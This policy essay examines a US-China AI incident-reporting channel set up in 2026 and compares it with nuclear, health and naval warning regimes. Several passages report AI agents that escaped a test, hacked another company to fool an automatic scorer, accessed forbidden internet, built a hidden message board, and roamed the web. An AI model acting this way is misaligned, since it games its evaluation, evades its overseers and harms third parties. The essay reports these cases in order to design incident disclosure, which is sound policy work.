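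Who runs the channel also matters. In Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* advises against repeating that mismatch. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side that year and treated the talks as risk management. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. In 2026 the Treasury took the lead, but American developers don't send their incident reports to the Treasury. If an alert from Beijing arrived there at night, someone would have to know which agency or company to contact.

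### What happened in November

Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

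The main result on AI concerned weapons. Bessent announced the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement, but the Reuters report doesn't mention these guardrails or the incident channel.

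As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or the opening of the channel. Officials may have met privately or counted the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Either way, the public still does not know what triggers an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An incident channel may survive this disagreement because it does not commit either country to any regulation.

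### Three older warning systems

Rival states have agreed to warn one another about accidents before, and those agreements were more specific.

| Arrangement | What a state must report | Deadline | Who handles it | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for safety in another state | "Forthwith" | National contact points on duty at all hours, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause, the release, the weather and monitoring results |
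| International Health Regulations, revised 2005 | A health event that meets at least two of four tests | 24 hours after assessing it | National focal points on duty at all hours, and the World Health Organization (WHO) | Case definitions, laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths |
| US-Soviet incidents at sea agreement, 1972 | Collisions, damage and other incidents between the two sides' ships and aircraft | None, but a yearly review | Naval attachés | "Appropriate information" |
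| US-China AI channel, 2026 | "Incidents", which Bessent describes as serious | None published | Not announced | Not announced |

The nuclear convention followed the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms had gone off that morning at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Governments adopted the convention five months later, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined.

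States can still stay silent about an incident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported releasing it. Researchers later concluded that the likely source was Russia's Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied this. Too little ruthenium reached other countries to endanger health there, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report a release even if one had occurred. As with California's law on frontier models, a threshold based on serious harm excluded an event that others would have wanted to know about.

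Under a broader threshold, states can be required to report an unfamiliar illness before anyone knows its cause. When SARS, a dangerous new lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, the international health rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China told the WHO about the outbreak in February 2003, after rumours had spread. The revised rules cover any event that meets at least two of four tests: its effects are serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it may spread abroad, or it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

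The WHO may also use unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO used this rule in the Covid-19 outbreak. On 31 December 2019 its China office found a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. It asked for details the next day, and China replied on 3 January, about a day late. The WHO had heard within weeks of the first known cases, compared with about three months for SARS, though the internet probably explains part of the difference.

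China reported the outbreak but withheld the virus's genome, which other countries needed to recognise the disease, for more than a week. Chinese laboratories had decoded the genome by the first days of January. It became public only on 11 January, when a Shanghai team released it through a colleague in Australia. Laboratories elsewhere could then start designing tests.

A government may hesitate to report an incident for fear that other countries will punish it. South Africa promptly told the WHO about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. Similarly, if China reported that a popular Chinese model had begun deleting files, the US could use the report to justify banning all Chinese models, and China would be more reluctant to report the next incident.

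The naval agreement is the closest precedent in that two rivals negotiated it directly. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other, and some collided. The 1972 agreement bans simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships, and requires three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea. Sean Lynn-Jones judged in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that serious incidents became less common, partly because naval officers handled complaints in private.

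The two navies had reason to be honest with each other, because the other ship's crew would have contradicted a captain who invented a collision, and both navies risked losing sailors. When an AI developer's agents misbehave inside its own network, no outsider is there to contradict the developer's report.

The United States and China have had trouble using the emergency channels they already have. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent about 12 hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, and his ministry said Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for dialogue. The two militaries have now agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication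 as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's September list. This history is a reason to give an AI channel a duty officer with standing permission to answer, so that a technical warning doesn't wait for a political decision.

### Emergency warnings and routine pooling

All three older systems were built mainly for events that are easy to notice. An emergency channel works when somebody already knows that something has gone badly wrong. It can't reveal a fault that looks minor each time it occurs, because no single occurrence would justify a call.

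In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. Nobody was hurt. Eighteen months later the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there had not learned of the earlier mistake and repeated it, and part of the reactor core melted. An international hotline would not have helped, because the event in Ohio was not an emergency. Nuclear authorities later set up an international system for reporting lessons from such events. The United States, Russia and China take part, and the system runs separately from the accident convention.

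A small calculation suggests how much two countries could gain by routinely pooling reports. Suppose companies in both use an open-weight model with a fault that deletes backup files. Each country's incident office normally receives one report of deleted backups every two years, and the fault raises this to three a year. If each office investigates after four reports in a year, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will investigate. An analyst who sees both countries' reports and investigates after five in a year has a 71% chance of investigating. Either way, false alarms would occur in about 0.4% of years.

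A gain of 13 percentage points is useful but modest. It depends on each country having already gathered its own reports in one place, which the United States has not done, and on the fault occurring in both countries. If only Chinese companies used the model, American reports would add nothing. Pooling is therefore most useful for failures of widely shared open-weight models and for faults that many developers' training methods produce independently, such as agents exploiting flaws in the program that scores them.

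The dialogue could do this work even if the channel can't. Officials are supposed to exchange views on risks at its meetings, so they could bring a table of incidents to each one, much as the two navies review the year's encounters. Nothing published so far commits them to doing so.

### A ladder of disclosure

A government that shares an incident can choose among at least five levels of detail. The table applies them to the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, imagining that the US government was deciding what to tell China.

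| What the sender discloses | In the Hugging Face case | What the recipient can do | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| That an event occurred | Agents under test at an American developer had escaped | Avoid mistaking the activity for an attack | That a developer lost control of its agents |
| Type and severity | They broke into another company's systems; nobody was hurt | Judge the urgency and count similar events | Roughly what the model can do |
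| Signs for recognising it | The agents' usernames, phrases and server addresses | Search its own records for more cases | Which traces the sender can detect |
| Root cause | The agents wanted to fool an automatic scorer and found a way online | Look for the same fault in its own tests | How the developer trains and secures its models |
| Technical detail open to misuse | Full logs and the methods of attack | Reproduce the failure and test repairs | How to repeat the attack |

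Telling a rival state that an incident has happened reveals little and could prevent a crisis. Suppose AI agents escape from a test in Shanghai and start probing an American power company. The company sees traffic from China and calls the FBI. A text published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that, amid so much mistrust, governments could easily take such an incident for intentional escalation. China could send a short message saying that the agents had escaped and that their operator would cut them off by 4 a.m. American officials could then check whether the probing stopped on time. China would have to admit an embarrassing mistake, but it would reveal almost nothing about the model's design.

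Sharing an incident's severity reveals more, since a report that an agent defeated a bank's defences shows something of what the agent can do. Much of the benefit comes from using the same scale. Nuclear regulators have rated events from 1 to 7 since the 1990s, so a reader in any country knows that a 2 is a safety problem and a 7 is an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. AI has no scale that both governments accept. Agreeing on one would disclose no secrets and would help them decide when to use the channel.

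Recognition signs probably offer the most benefit relative to the risk of sharing them. The volunteers who tracked rogue AI agents across the web in September 2026 needed little more than odd usernames and phrases. A Chinese university with the same list could have searched its own servers the same afternoon. The risk is that a hostile spy agency could learn which traces the other side looks for and avoid leaving them. That risk is serious when the agents belong to such an agency, but the signs stay useful for longer when the agents have escaped from a test, because nobody is adjusting their behaviour to evade foreign investigators.

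The benefits and risks of sharing root causes are more evenly matched. A developer that learns why another company's agents cheated can check its own training for the same problem, which a list of usernames would not help it do. But an explanation may expose training methods that took years to develop. It could also help a rival build more reliable agents, including for military use. Early explanations can also be wrong. OpenAI, for example, at first thought its agents were looking for the answers to the test. A sensible rule might require a first alert within hours and leave the cause for later.

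The causes of the breach are already partly public because OpenAI published a technical report in August, which Chinese developers could read without offering anything in return. American readers have no comparable account of an escape at a Chinese laboratory, so the United States would probably learn more from an equal exchange. That also gives China less reason to agree to one. China would mainly gain earlier notice, since OpenAI's staff first saw forbidden internet access in May, three months before the report.

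The last level, detail that others could misuse, should rarely go to another government. Attack code that helps a defender test a repair also works against every unrepaired system. The company whose software contains the flaw usually needs the detail most. China's vulnerability rules would let a Chinese laboratory give the detail to an American supplier, and Beijing could tell Washington only that a repair was urgent.

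*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) supports this kind of sorting, arguing that the danger of cooperation between rivals depends on the subject. It considers whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It finds that research on shared protocols and on verification, meaning ways to check what another party has done with its AI, is relatively suitable. The paper covers joint research, not incident reports, so its findings apply only roughly here. A common reporting form and severity scale would count as shared protocols, while full logs of an attack raise all three concerns.

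### Why sceptics would share little, and how supporters answer

A rival may report selectively or lie. China could report the failures of American models but not those of Chinese ones, and the United States could do the reverse. A false alert could also do damage by persuading a developer to withdraw a sound model for a week. Sceptics can cite the 2017 ruthenium release as evidence that even a binding treaty doesn't make a government admit to an accident.

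Supporters answer that the affected party can often check an alert for itself. Sweden detected the fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow announced the accident, and Hugging Face had detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. If an alert describes signs of the incident, the recipient can search its own records for them. If it finds nothing, it can give the alert less weight and trust the sender less next time. But this check works only when an incident reaches somebody else's systems. No outsider could have noticed the message board that OpenAI's agents built in May, so a similar board in a Chinese laboratory would stay secret for as long as the laboratory wanted.

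A state could also use an incident channel to disguise a deliberate attack as an accident. After attacking an American power grid, China could claim that an experimental agent had escaped, and American agencies would be open to the same suspicion after an attack on a Chinese grid. The wording of a report can't prove that the escape was real, but the victim could ask the sender to stop the activity immediately, share the signs of it and help with repairs. A spy agency might do all three to keep up the story, but it would at least lose the access it had gained.

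Espionage is a danger even when both sides are honest. If American officials keep asking about one type of intrusion, their Chinese counterparts may infer that American companies can't detect it. A request for logs can also be a way to gather intelligence. The same risk existed at sea, where navies had spied on each other's ships for years. The naval agreement worked partly because it didn't require either side to explain what its ships were doing.

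Theft of technology is the most immediate American complaint. The White House accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). Chinese developers were suspected of using thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from American models. Training a model on another's outputs is called distillation. On 8 September, less than three weeks before the agreement on the channel, three US security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

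American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, which is a good reason not to share full logs with China, since logs contain the kind of output that is useful for distillation. A short notice that agents have escaped carries little of that risk, because two sentences and a severity score are too little to train a competing model on. Distillation may even make warnings more useful, since a model trained on another's outputs can pick up some of its faults. If the accusation is true, a fault in an American model could later appear in a Chinese one that American companies download.

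There is suspicion on the Chinese side as well. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that, according to Chinese state media and commentators, Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was pulling ahead, and would tighten controls on China's AI development anyway. The US Commerce Department did tighten restrictions on advanced chips three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Chinese authorities also have technology to protect, and Quartz reported that they were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models.

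Other Chinese views are more favourable to sharing. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". This wording puts deliberate abuse first, so Chinese officials might be readier to report a criminal's use of a model than an escape from one of their own laboratories. Xiao argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. The Tsinghua text adds that neither country gains if small groups can use AI to obtain biological capabilities that once required a state laboratory. Biological misuse may be one of the easier subjects for the two governments to warn each other about, because both could be victims and either could report an attempt without revealing how its models work.

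A neutral intermediary could ease some of the distrust. Each government could send it monthly counts of incidents by type, and the intermediary would alert both only when the combined total for a type was unusually high. Neither would see the other's figures. In the example of the deleted backups, the intermediary would detect the fault as often as an analyst with both sets of reports, though investigators would still need details afterwards.

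An intermediary that both the United States and China accept would be hard to find. The WHO and the International Atomic Energy Agency had decades of technical work behind them before they took on that role, and the United States left the WHO in January 2026. Trump's opposition to global AI rules makes a new international agency unlikely for now. The UK's AI Security Institute has the expertise, but Beijing would probably not regard a close American ally as neutral. Singapore may be more acceptable, since it brought American and Chinese researchers together in 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research.

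The other common reply is to keep the scope narrow. The naval agreement left out submerged submarines, and the nuclear convention makes reporting nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. Both might have failed if they had covered the most secret systems. An AI channel would also be easier to agree on if it excluded military models. Exempting unreleased commercial models as well would weaken the channel much more, because the exemption would cover the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.
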